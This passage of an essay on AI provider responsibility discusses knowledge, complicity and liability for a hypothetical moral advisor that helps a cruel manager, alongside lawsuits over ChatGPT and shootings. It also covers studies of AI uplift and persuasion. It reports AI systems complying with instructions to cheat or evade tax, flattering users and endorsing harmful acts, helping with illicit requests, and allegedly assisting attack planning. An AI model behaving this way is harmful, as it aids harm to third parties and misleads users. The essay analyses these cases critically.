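However, the excuse covers only harm that the provider could not reasonably have prevented, and the harm the manager did probably doesn't qualify. His request was openly cruel, so almost any serious precaution would have caught it more readily than a subtler bully's. The benefits to other users could justify offering them an advisor, but refusing his request would not have reduced those benefits.

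## What the provider knew, and what the law makes of it

Refusing the manager would not have made other users worse off, but a provider can refuse him only if it can tell him apart from them. Its staff may know that the advisor has cruel users without knowing that he is one, and the four views differ on how much this matters.

### Knowing about some users and knowing about one

A company has general knowledge when it knows that some users will do wrong, and particular knowledge when it knows that a specific user is about to commit a specific wrong. In the invented example, 5,000 of the advisor's 1,000,000 users are cruel. The company can be sure that it has thousands of cruel users, but a user picked at random has only a 0.5% chance of being one.

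On Pepper's view, a lawyer may know exactly what a client intends and still help, provided the client's plan is lawful. If only added harm counts, the total is the same whether or not the provider knew. Knowledge matters most if the provider is treated as an accomplice, because it largely determines the responsibility factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula. On the risk view, general knowledge can be enough to make releasing the advisor reckless, months before the manager signs up.

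Particular knowledge counts for more than general knowledge, even when it covers far less harm. A company with only general knowledge foresees 5,000 extra acts of cruelty a year, while an employee who has read the manager's messages foresees a handful. Yet most people would think worse of the employee if she went on helping him. This is probably because she has less excuse, since she could stop by refusing one man. A company that knows nothing about individual users can be certain of stopping the cruel ones only by closing the advisor to 995,000 decent people as well.

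If this is right, then when closing an advisor would sacrifice little good, knowing that it has cruel users should be just as damning as knowing who they are. If 95% of its users were cruel, for example, the provider would deserve severe blame for keeping it open, even if it couldn't name any of them.

Knowledge about a particular user also comes in degrees. Suppose a provider has 5,000 cruel users and 995,000 decent ones, and its software flags 90% of the cruel users and wrongly flags 1% of the decent ones. It flags 4,500 cruel users and 9,950 decent ones, so a flagged user has about a 31% chance of being cruel. Employees then read all the flagged conversations, clearing 95% of the decent users and, by mistake, 10% of the cruel ones. About 4,050 cruel users and 500 decent ones remain flagged, and the chance rises to 89%. The software's flag gives the company a reason for suspicion, but to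 get much closer to knowledge, its staff have to read the private conversations of 9,950 innocent people.

### Arranging not to know

A company might prefer not to find out. In "Contrived Ignorance" (1999), Luban, Pepper's critic, wrote about lawyers who avoid asking a client questions because the answers would oblige them to act. He distinguished the fox, who arranges not to know so that he can deny it later, from the ostrich, who hides from a fact he would find hard to face. The fox seems at least as bad as someone who knows. To judge the ostrich, Luban thought, we should consider what he would have done if he had known.

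The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that courts should treat wilful ignorance as knowledge only when it is as culpable as knowledge. He connects this to how badly a person has breached a duty to inform themselves. Two AI companies might both delete every conversation after an hour, one to protect its users from hackers and the other to avoid keeping evidence that could be used against it. Neither would know about the manager, but the second would be more to blame for its ignorance. A company that kept everything useful for advertising and deleted only the safety flags would have trouble claiming that it cared about privacy.

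The US Supreme Court set a demanding test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that thinks any given user has a 0.5% chance of being cruel is far from meeting that test. Even a flag that raises the chance to 31% might not be enough in court, though a decent person would want to check if they thought the odds of helping to torment somebody were that high.

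### When the advisor already has a file on him

A value-faithful advisor has to learn far more about its customers' morals than most businesses do, because it can't serve values it hasn't identified. O'Neill and colleagues expect a personalised advisor to need data about a user's values and beliefs, and possibly "quite an in-depth model" of the user's moral psychology. It might get this data from surveys, follow-up questions, the user's reactions to its advice, or the user's behaviour. The model could include patterns the user has never noticed, so after a few months the manager's file might describe his cruelty better than he could.

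Even if nobody at the company has ever opened the user's file, its software uses the file every time it advises him. We say that a company knows a customer's address if its computers send him a bill each month, even if no employee has read it. A defender could compare the file to the contents of a safe-deposit box, which the bank doesn't know, but the bank does nothing with those contents.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about individuals in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Their character Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in his notebook. They count the address among his beliefs because he uses the notebook as other people use memory. By the same reasoning, the company believes that the manager enjoys humiliating people.

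The argument works better for showing that a company knows a user's address than for showing that it is guilty of helping him. The software may store the user's cruelty as a preference, like a dislike of early meetings, without marking it as a reason to refuse. And when we blame someone for knowingly helping, we normally assume that a person had the chance to think about what they knew and stop. Nobody at the company had that chance if nobody opened the file. American courts have sometimes combined what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved an instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, but that sum doesn't include a file that none of them has read.

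The file does not show that anyone knew about the manager, but it makes it hard for the company to claim that it could not have known, since the company built a system to find out exactly this sort of thing. The company also used its records to help the manager but not his subordinate, which looks more like indifference than bad luck.

### The price of looking

O'Neill and colleagues give good reasons not to let staff browse these files. Employers, landlords, spouses, governments and divorce lawyers would like to see them. Thieves could use them for blackmail, and a regime could use them to find dissidents. The files could even reveal something about people who never used the advisor, because someone could use patterns among users to make guesses about everyone else.

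People object even when reviewers are only checking chatbot conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it had misled them about privacy because outside contractors review millions of conversations. An advisor's users would probably have more to hide. Someone ashamed of a violent impulse might not ask for help resisting it if a stranger could be reading. The manager might also learn to describe his aims more politely.

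But looking can mean that the software declines a request, that an employee reads the conversation, or that the company tells the police or the victim. Only the last two expose the manager's private life to anybody new. The software already has to process his message to answer it, so it could decline instead. Privacy is a strong objection to reading everybody's file, but it gives the company hardly any reason to help him.

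### What courts require of an accomplice

Judges have long disagreed about whether a helper must want the crime to happen. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must wish to bring about the crime he takes part in. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another appeals court held that knowledge was enough in serious cases. It said that a man who sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged the full price. The English judge Patrick Devlin agreed in 1958 that such a seller could be an accomplice even if he cared only about his profit and not whether the victim lived.

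The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, follows Hand in requiring that an accomplice act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. New York compromises by keeping full accomplice liability for people who intend the crime and having a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for those who provide the means while believing that the other person probably intends a crime.

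Civil courts also hold people liable for aiding a wrong. In the leading American case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the court required little specific knowledge of the wrong. A burglar had killed a householder who surprised him, and the woman who lived with the burglar had kept accounts of his sales of stolen goods. She had not known about the killing or wanted it, but the court held her liable for it because she knew he was doing something illegal at night and violence was a foreseeable result.

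The Supreme Court started from that case in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and that their recommendation software had promoted its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had treated the group much as they treated everyone else, at a distance and with indifference, using software that matched any kind of content with the people likely to view it.

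The Court left open the possibility that suppliers could be liable if they provide a service in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), about a drug company that kept mailing morphine to a small-town doctor. The company was convicted of conspiracy, partly on the evidence of its own sales records, which showed that he ordered far more than any lawful practice could need.

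Two years after *Taamneh*, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided the illegal sale of guns to drug cartels. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers broke the law but kept supplying them. The Court replied that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and that failing to police dealers more strictly was at most indifference.

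Under these decisions, a provider that knew only that some of its users were cruel would have a good chance of avoiding liability for aiding them. It could argue that its advisor, like Twitter's software, treats all users' aims alike. This argument is weaker for the advisor, which writes the manager a plan, than for Twitter, which passed on posts that other people had written. A provider that had flagged the manager would be closer to the company in *Direct Sales*.

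Critics mostly accuse the provider of the same kind of indifference that the Court excused. Judges have reasons for leniency that the rest of us may not have. If indifference were enough for liability, anyone who sold to the public could be sued for what customers did, however little the seller had helped them. Moral blame can be slight, so we can blame an indifferent company a little without ruining it.

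### Liability without a shared purpose

A victim can also sue for negligence or under product liability law, and neither requires proof that the company wanted the crime or joined in. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm. American courts usually find no duty to protect a stranger from someone else, but they make exceptions, as in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The killer's free choice was no defence, because the therapist's duty was to guard against that choice.

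Product liability usually depends on whether a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, so the central issue is often whether a safer design was available. This is close to the risk view. But the rules cover products, and Harrison Dupré explains in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* that technology companies would rather have courts see their creations as services. She describes a May 2025 ruling on Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. A mother blamed the company for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go forward. According to ABC News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, the judge also said that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech at that stage. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a user who harmed himself,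 so it offers little guidance on harm to third parties.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. A court that found the advisor defective could therefore make the provider pay the subordinate in full.

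She would still face two difficulties. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and most humiliation isn't. It also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book, so the provider could argue that its advice was information and not part of the software.

### The Florida State University cases

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, has pleaded not guilty. A judge has postponed his trial to June 2027, according to WLRN's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

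The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead men, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that Ikner planned the attack with information from ChatGPT, which they call a co-conspirator (CNA, 2026). Their claims include gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn (Gold, 2026). They argue that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people (EIN Presswire, 2026). A survivor who sued in August alleges that ChatGPT also failed to pass the conversations to a human reviewer.

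OpenAI's public defence has been that ChatGPT gave factual answers which anyone could find "broadly across public sources on the internet", and that it did not encourage anything illegal. That the answers were available elsewhere at most reduces OpenAI's blame. The defence also suggests that each answer was innocuous, but the family's complaint is about the conversations as a whole, and OpenAI seems to accept that the whole can matter more than its parts. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which the company wrote that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests "something more concerning".

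OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman, Ikner, planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company says it identified an account it believed was his only after the shooting. If so, the case resembles the manager's unopened file, because the information was in OpenAI's systems but perhaps no employee had read it. Whether OpenAI *could* have known is a question of evidence rather than principle, because it depends on what its software could have detected before the shooting.

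By October, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It had also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and Chabba's widow replied that this can't shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Reportedly, no court had decided by early December whether the company was liable.

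Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) reports that Florida treats a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, so prosecutors could try to apply that rule to the company or to people who worked on the system. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on threats of harm, which might show what its staff expected. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder", but prosecutors would have to show what people at OpenAI knew or intended. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September he said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. That may mean he doubts existing law is enough.

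States have also brought civil cases that don't depend on proving complicity. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. In September the state asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision, and Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reported in November that the request was still undecided. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight other attorneys general each sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable users at risk. These claims concern what the company told its customers, so they could succeed even if nobody at OpenAI knew of any gunman.

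### Tumbler Ridge and the flagged account

The plaintiffs in the cases about Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the provider knew much more. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software had flagged her account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they also allege that a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders overruled it and only closed the account. She then opened another account.

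OpenAI admits banning the account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not reporting it to the police. The company denies that the people who make these decisions fail to prioritise safety. It also denies the plaintiffs' claim that its head of global affairs was involved in the original decision.

If the allegations are true, some employees had more than general knowledge, but it is less clear that they knew about this attack in particular. They may have known she was dangerous without knowing where or when she would act. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A threat made eight months before an attack might be credible without seeming imminent. But if the police are better placed to investigate, uncertainty about the date is a reason to tell them sooner.

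If OpenAI's systems didn't connect her second account with the first, the people who had read her messages wouldn't have known she was back. Their ignorance would be blameless only if the company had made a reasonable effort to recognise people it had banned.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. According to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the victims' claims, arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear them. A dismissal on that ground would not decide who was to blame.

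In a Connecticut case at the other extreme, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions that she was spying on him. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that the conversations he made public contain no discussion of killing anyone. A reviewer might have seen that he was ill but not that she was in danger. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by his estate, but only because it differed enough from a separate suit over his mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

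### The North Carolina suit

In November 2026, a North Carolina man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. He says it affirmed her unfounded fears about him over hundreds of conversations and supplied practical details (CBS News, *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*, 2026). He also alleges that it wrote her a "personalized plan" (Berg, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, 2026). OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Prosecutors had charged the wife with attempted murder but dropped the charges in April for insufficient evidence (Attack of the Fanboy, *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*), so nobody has established that there was a crime.

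As alleged, this is the closest of the cases to the manager's, because the chatbot adapted its help to one user and one intended victim. But the husband also says that ChatGPT strengthened his wife's false beliefs about him. A good value-faithful advisor would have corrected those beliefs, and she might then have had no wish to hurt him. If the allegations are true, the harm came partly from ChatGPT being a bad advisor. The manager has no such mistake to correct, so the manager's advisor does harm by doing its job well.

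### From chatbots to moral advisors

ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and OpenAI says that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence". The plaintiffs are therefore complaining about safeguards that failed or were too weak. A purely value-faithful advisor would have no such safeguards. Its provider could hardly say, as OpenAI does, that it never encouraged the user's aims, because the advisor is meant to encourage people to live by their own values. The provider would also find it harder to say that it could not have known those aims.

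The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs mainly blame OpenAI for staying silent, which is different from blaming it for giving advice. Someone who overhears a plan may have a duty to report it even if they didn't help with it. Similarly, a provider could have a duty to warn even if its advisor had refused every request. If there was nobody to warn, the provider could still be to blame for the advice its advisor gave.

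A court could also dismiss a case because the victims sued in the wrong country, or because the law imposes no duty to warn, without changing how much moral blame the company bears. A verdict against the company might not establish moral blame, since a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect without being at fault.

The manager's subordinate might never get her case to court. All of these cases involve deaths or an alleged attempt to kill, while what he does to her may be legal, in which case there is no crime to abet and nothing for the police to investigate. But if the provider's employees had read his messages and let the advisor keep helping him, they would have known what he was doing to her and could have ended that help the same afternoon.

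## How much harm the help adds to what users could already do

Ending the advice would have spared the subordinate only the harm the advice was adding. OpenAI has publicly defended itself in the Florida cases by saying that anyone could have found the same facts on the internet, which implies that ChatGPT's answers added little. A provider can say this about almost any misuse, and researchers can check it by comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't. Some of the most careful comparisons concern laboratory biology and political persuasion, which are very different from bullying at work. Studies of everyday wrongdoing are closer to the manager's case, but they mostly don't measure harm to a victim.

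### What a good test needs

Suppose researchers gave an AI advisor to 100 cruel managers, who then humiliated people 300 times over the next year. That count alone wouldn't show how much harm the advisor added, since the managers might have humiliated people 290 times without it. The researchers would need to compare them with similar managers who had only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, a bookshop and colleagues to ask. If the comparison group had none of these, the study would overstate the harm the advisor adds.

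The researchers would also have to measure what happened to the victims, because the manager could lose his nerve or get the timing wrong even if an expert might call the advisor's plan devastating. The users should resemble the people we are worried about in purpose as well as skill. The models should also be current, which is difficult because companies often replace their models before a trial of them is published.

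If the group with AI does R times as much harm as the group without it, AI has added 1 − 1/R of the first group's harm. That is a third when R is 1.5, as in the first invented case with a million users, and half when R is 2. So the claim that most of the harm would have happened anyway is true as long as R is below 2.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many researchers fear that AI models will let amateurs do dangerous biology that used to take years of training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance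 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the others did, though chance could just barely explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

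Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they decided on afterwards. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that estimate is right, AI adds about 30% of the successes among novices who use it, and the rest would have happened anyway. At the top of the interval, AI adds 62% of them, and at the bottom, it makes success less likely.

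In this domain, the claim that most of the harm would have happened anyway has some support, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, but the actual rates were both much lower.

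The trial could not count newcomers either, since everyone in it had signed up to try. Outside a laboratory, a beginner who can't work out where to start may give up, and the participants with AI were more likely to get started. Suppose that AI led 50% more people to make an attempt and also made each attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed. There would then be 2.13 times as many successes, and 53% of them would not have happened without AI. A fairly modest number of newcomers would therefore make the claim false.

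The trial also doesn't isolate what each company's models add. The comparison group had no AI at all, so the trial estimates the combined effect of three companies' models. Any one of the companies could say that its own contribution is smaller, because a novice it turned away would still have the other two. Two rival providers escaped blame for most of the harm in the earlier example by the same argument, and the trial gives no reason to accept it.

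The models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing quickly.

It is hard to know what this implies for the manager. The novices needed steady hands and a feel for healthy cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. When a model recommended the wrong materials, they often couldn't tell. The manager works entirely with words, which an advisor can supply, and he can see from his subordinate's face whether a remark has worked. That suggests advice would help him more than it helped them. But he also starts with more skill than the novices did, because almost everyone has had some practice at hurting people's feelings.

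### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is closer to the manager's line of work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than any model in the biology trial. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI arguing for it.

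The human persuaders ranged from online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The last column shows the AI's lead divided by its total effect, which is the share of its persuasion that the human would not have matched.

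| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them | Share of AI's effect that is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 44% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 46% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 36% |

How much of the persuasion would have happened without AI depends on the user's own abilities and whom they could have hired. A political campaign that could have hired elite debaters would have got nearly two-thirds of the effect anyway, while someone with ordinary abilities and nobody to hire would have got about a third. Few swindlers employ elite debaters, so the one-third figure is probably the fairer baseline for most misuse.

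In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, so about 69% of the AI's effect was beyond what the professionals achieved.

A swindler, like a charity, has to persuade strangers to give him money, so these results count against the claim that most fraud by text message would succeed just as well without AI. They don't refute it, because a swindler also has to reach his victims and get past the bank, and the experiments didn't measure either.

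A value-faithful advisor, however, doesn't talk to the victim. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can produce. It replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The manager would face the same limits, because he has to deliver the advice himself at a meeting.

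The coaching was the closest thing to an advisor in these experiments. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they were only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that chance could explain. Advice seems to give people who are already very persuasive little of the AI's advantage. It might do more for a clumsy user, or for one who could consult the advisor before every message.

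The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving. This fading matters a good deal for elections, but it makes little difference to someone who has already sent the money.

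### Software that cheats for people

An advisor might also draw in people who would otherwise have behaved well, and some experiments on cheating measured something similar. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten rolls of a die and paid them by the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a simple program report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to tell the program exactly what to report for each number, and about 15% were when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

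About 5% of people cheated on their own, compared with 85% of those using the dial. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 94% of the cheating by dial would not have happened without it, and nearly all of that added cheating came from people who would otherwise have been honest. This contradicts the claim that most of it would have happened anyway, at least for a game with a few cents at stake and no visible victim.

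Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to spell out what they wanted. A value-faithful advisor has a somewhat similar effect, because the manager only tells it what he values and it works out the unpleasant details. But in their study the program also did the cheating, whereas the manager has to humiliate his subordinate himself. Some people who would happily turn a dial would probably be unwilling to do that.

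In an older experiment, people received advice from a machine but acted themselves. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports that advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, greatly increased dishonesty in a die-rolling task, even when people knew that a machine had written it. Advice in favour of honesty had no effect. GPT-2 was primitive by today's standards, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. But the experiment shows that a machine's advice can change what people do when they must act on it themselves, and that they may follow it more readily when they stand to gain money.

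### The helper who would have refused

Luban saw value in wrongdoers having to ask other people for help, because those people might refuse. Köbis and colleagues measured how often people and AI models refuse dishonest instructions. They had 390 people write instructions for the die-rolling task in ordinary language, then gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, who earned more if they followed them.

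Almost all the helpers followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied with 42% of instructions and GPT-4 with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second game, where participants could keep more of their earnings by evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, people complied with 26% of such instructions and GPT-4 with 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with most such instructions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

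If every fully dishonest instruction in the die-rolling game had gone to a human helper, humans would have carried out 42 of the 93 that GPT-4 did, or 45%. In the tax game, they would have carried out 26 of 61, or 43%. Slightly more than half of GPT-4's compliance is therefore in addition to what users could have got from human helpers.

A baseline that covers whatever other help was available should also include people who would have refused, because a colleague who refuses to help the manager can also try to talk him out of it, warn the subordinate or keep an eye on him at meetings. Suppose the manager would humiliate her twice a year if he kept his plans to himself, once if he had asked a colleague who refused and then watched him, and three times with the advisor's help. The advisor then adds one humiliation a year if he would otherwise have kept his plans to himself, but two if he would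 otherwise have asked that colleague.

This correction applies only to people who would have asked somebody, and many wouldn't have dared. Suppose 100 managers want help with humiliating someone, but only 20 would risk asking a person. If people complied at the die-rolling rate of 42%, about 8 managers would get help. If all 100 asked an AI that complied at GPT-4's rate, 93 would get help. The AI would therefore help about 85 more managers, although some of them would have been just as cruel without it.

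The experiments may exaggerate how often people refuse, because the helpers were strangers to the person instructing them and had only small sums at stake. A cruel man can choose his helper, and might turn to a friend who also dislikes the woman he wants to hurt. Köbis and colleagues found some evidence of such selection. When people could choose a helper after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, they preferred dishonest helpers, whether human or machine.

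A provider could also object that comparing its advisor with a human helper is out of date. If its advisor refused the manager, he would try another company's long before he asked a colleague. The compliance figures support this, since all the models tested complied fairly often. One company's refusal may therefore just send the manager to a rival AI that complies, but if the whole industry refused, he would have to ask a person, who might refuse too. A company that wants to be compared only with its rivals has to explain why the comparison with a person doesn't count, when the colleague stopped mattering only because it and its rivals all offered the same service.

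### Being told that you were right

Sometimes the manager may want reassurance more than a plan. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how readily 11 AI models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, give it. The models endorsed what users had done or meant to do 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were at fault. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a collection of harmful acts, such as lying about when documents were sent.

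Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from the forum, read a reply about it and wrote a message to the other person. About their own part in the quarrel, 75% of those who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read approval.

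These figures compare people who got approval from an AI with people who got disapproval, so they don't show how much worse people behave with a flattering AI than with none. There was no neutral group because the researchers found that people tended to take a neutral reply as approval. Part of the gap, perhaps most of it, could come from the critical model making people behave better. The experiment is a reasonable guide to the added harm if the user would otherwise have talked to a frank friend, but not if they would have brooded alone.

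Flattery from a person appears to do as much damage as flattery from an AI. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, people read identical replies labelled as written by either a person or an AI. They trusted the "person" more, but the label made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Any harm that AI adds would therefore come mostly from its flattering people more often. How much it adds also depends on whom the user would otherwise have talked to. The forum's readers were strangers with no friendship to protect, whereas the manager's drinking companions might well have told him what he wanted to hear.

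A value-faithful advisor isn't supposed to flatter anyone. If a user who prizes loyalty has let a friend down, the advisor will tell him so, and he may apologise. With the manager, it is hard to tell faithfulness from flattery, because he behaved well by his own standards. The experiments suggest how approval might keep someone who has already done wrong from making amends. But they tested ordinary people in fairly minor disputes, so they don't show whether approval would make a cruel person crueller, or whether most of his cruelty would have happened anyway.

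### Willingness to help and harm that follows

A model can agree to help with wrongdoing without any harm resulting. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured only models' willingness to help, which they call "complicit facilitation". They used court judgments from China and the United States to write 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of offence, and gave them to ten AI models from 2024 and 2025. Another model judged the answers by fixed rules, and people checked its reliability.

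GPT-4o helped with about 43% of the requests in both countries. On the American requests, Llama 3.1 helped with about 15% and mostly gave curt refusals to the rest, while Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, helped with about 75%.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely on the Chinese cases, helped less with violent crimes and offences that carry long sentences than with the minor offences that make up most court cases. Models also helped people invent excuses for an offence more often than they helped them commit it. The manager's cruelty may not be an offence, so the test doesn't cover it. But if the pattern extends to conduct that isn't criminal, he would meet very little resistance, and even less if he asked how to pass off a humiliation as honest feedback.

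These results mainly support a provider's claim that its help was replaceable, since someone the most cautious model turned away in 2025 could probably have found another model that would help. They don't establish that the harm would have happened anyway, because nobody in the study acted on the answers.

A model can give usable help far more often than it changes what users do. For example, if it gives usable help with 43 of 100 requests, half of those 43 users act on it, and half of those who act would have done the same without it, the model has changed what about 11 people did. The last two proportions are invented and could easily be higher or lower. The biology trial is a real example of this gap, since its models gave novices a great deal of help, with the safety classifiers switched off, and hardly anyone finished.

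### Stalking, harassment and abuse at home

None of these experiments measured stalking, harassment or violence between partners, so they don't test the claim that most of that harm would have happened anyway. The figure of 1.4 from the biology trial is not a reliable estimate for these harms, because an abusive husband has little in common with a student learning to grow cells.

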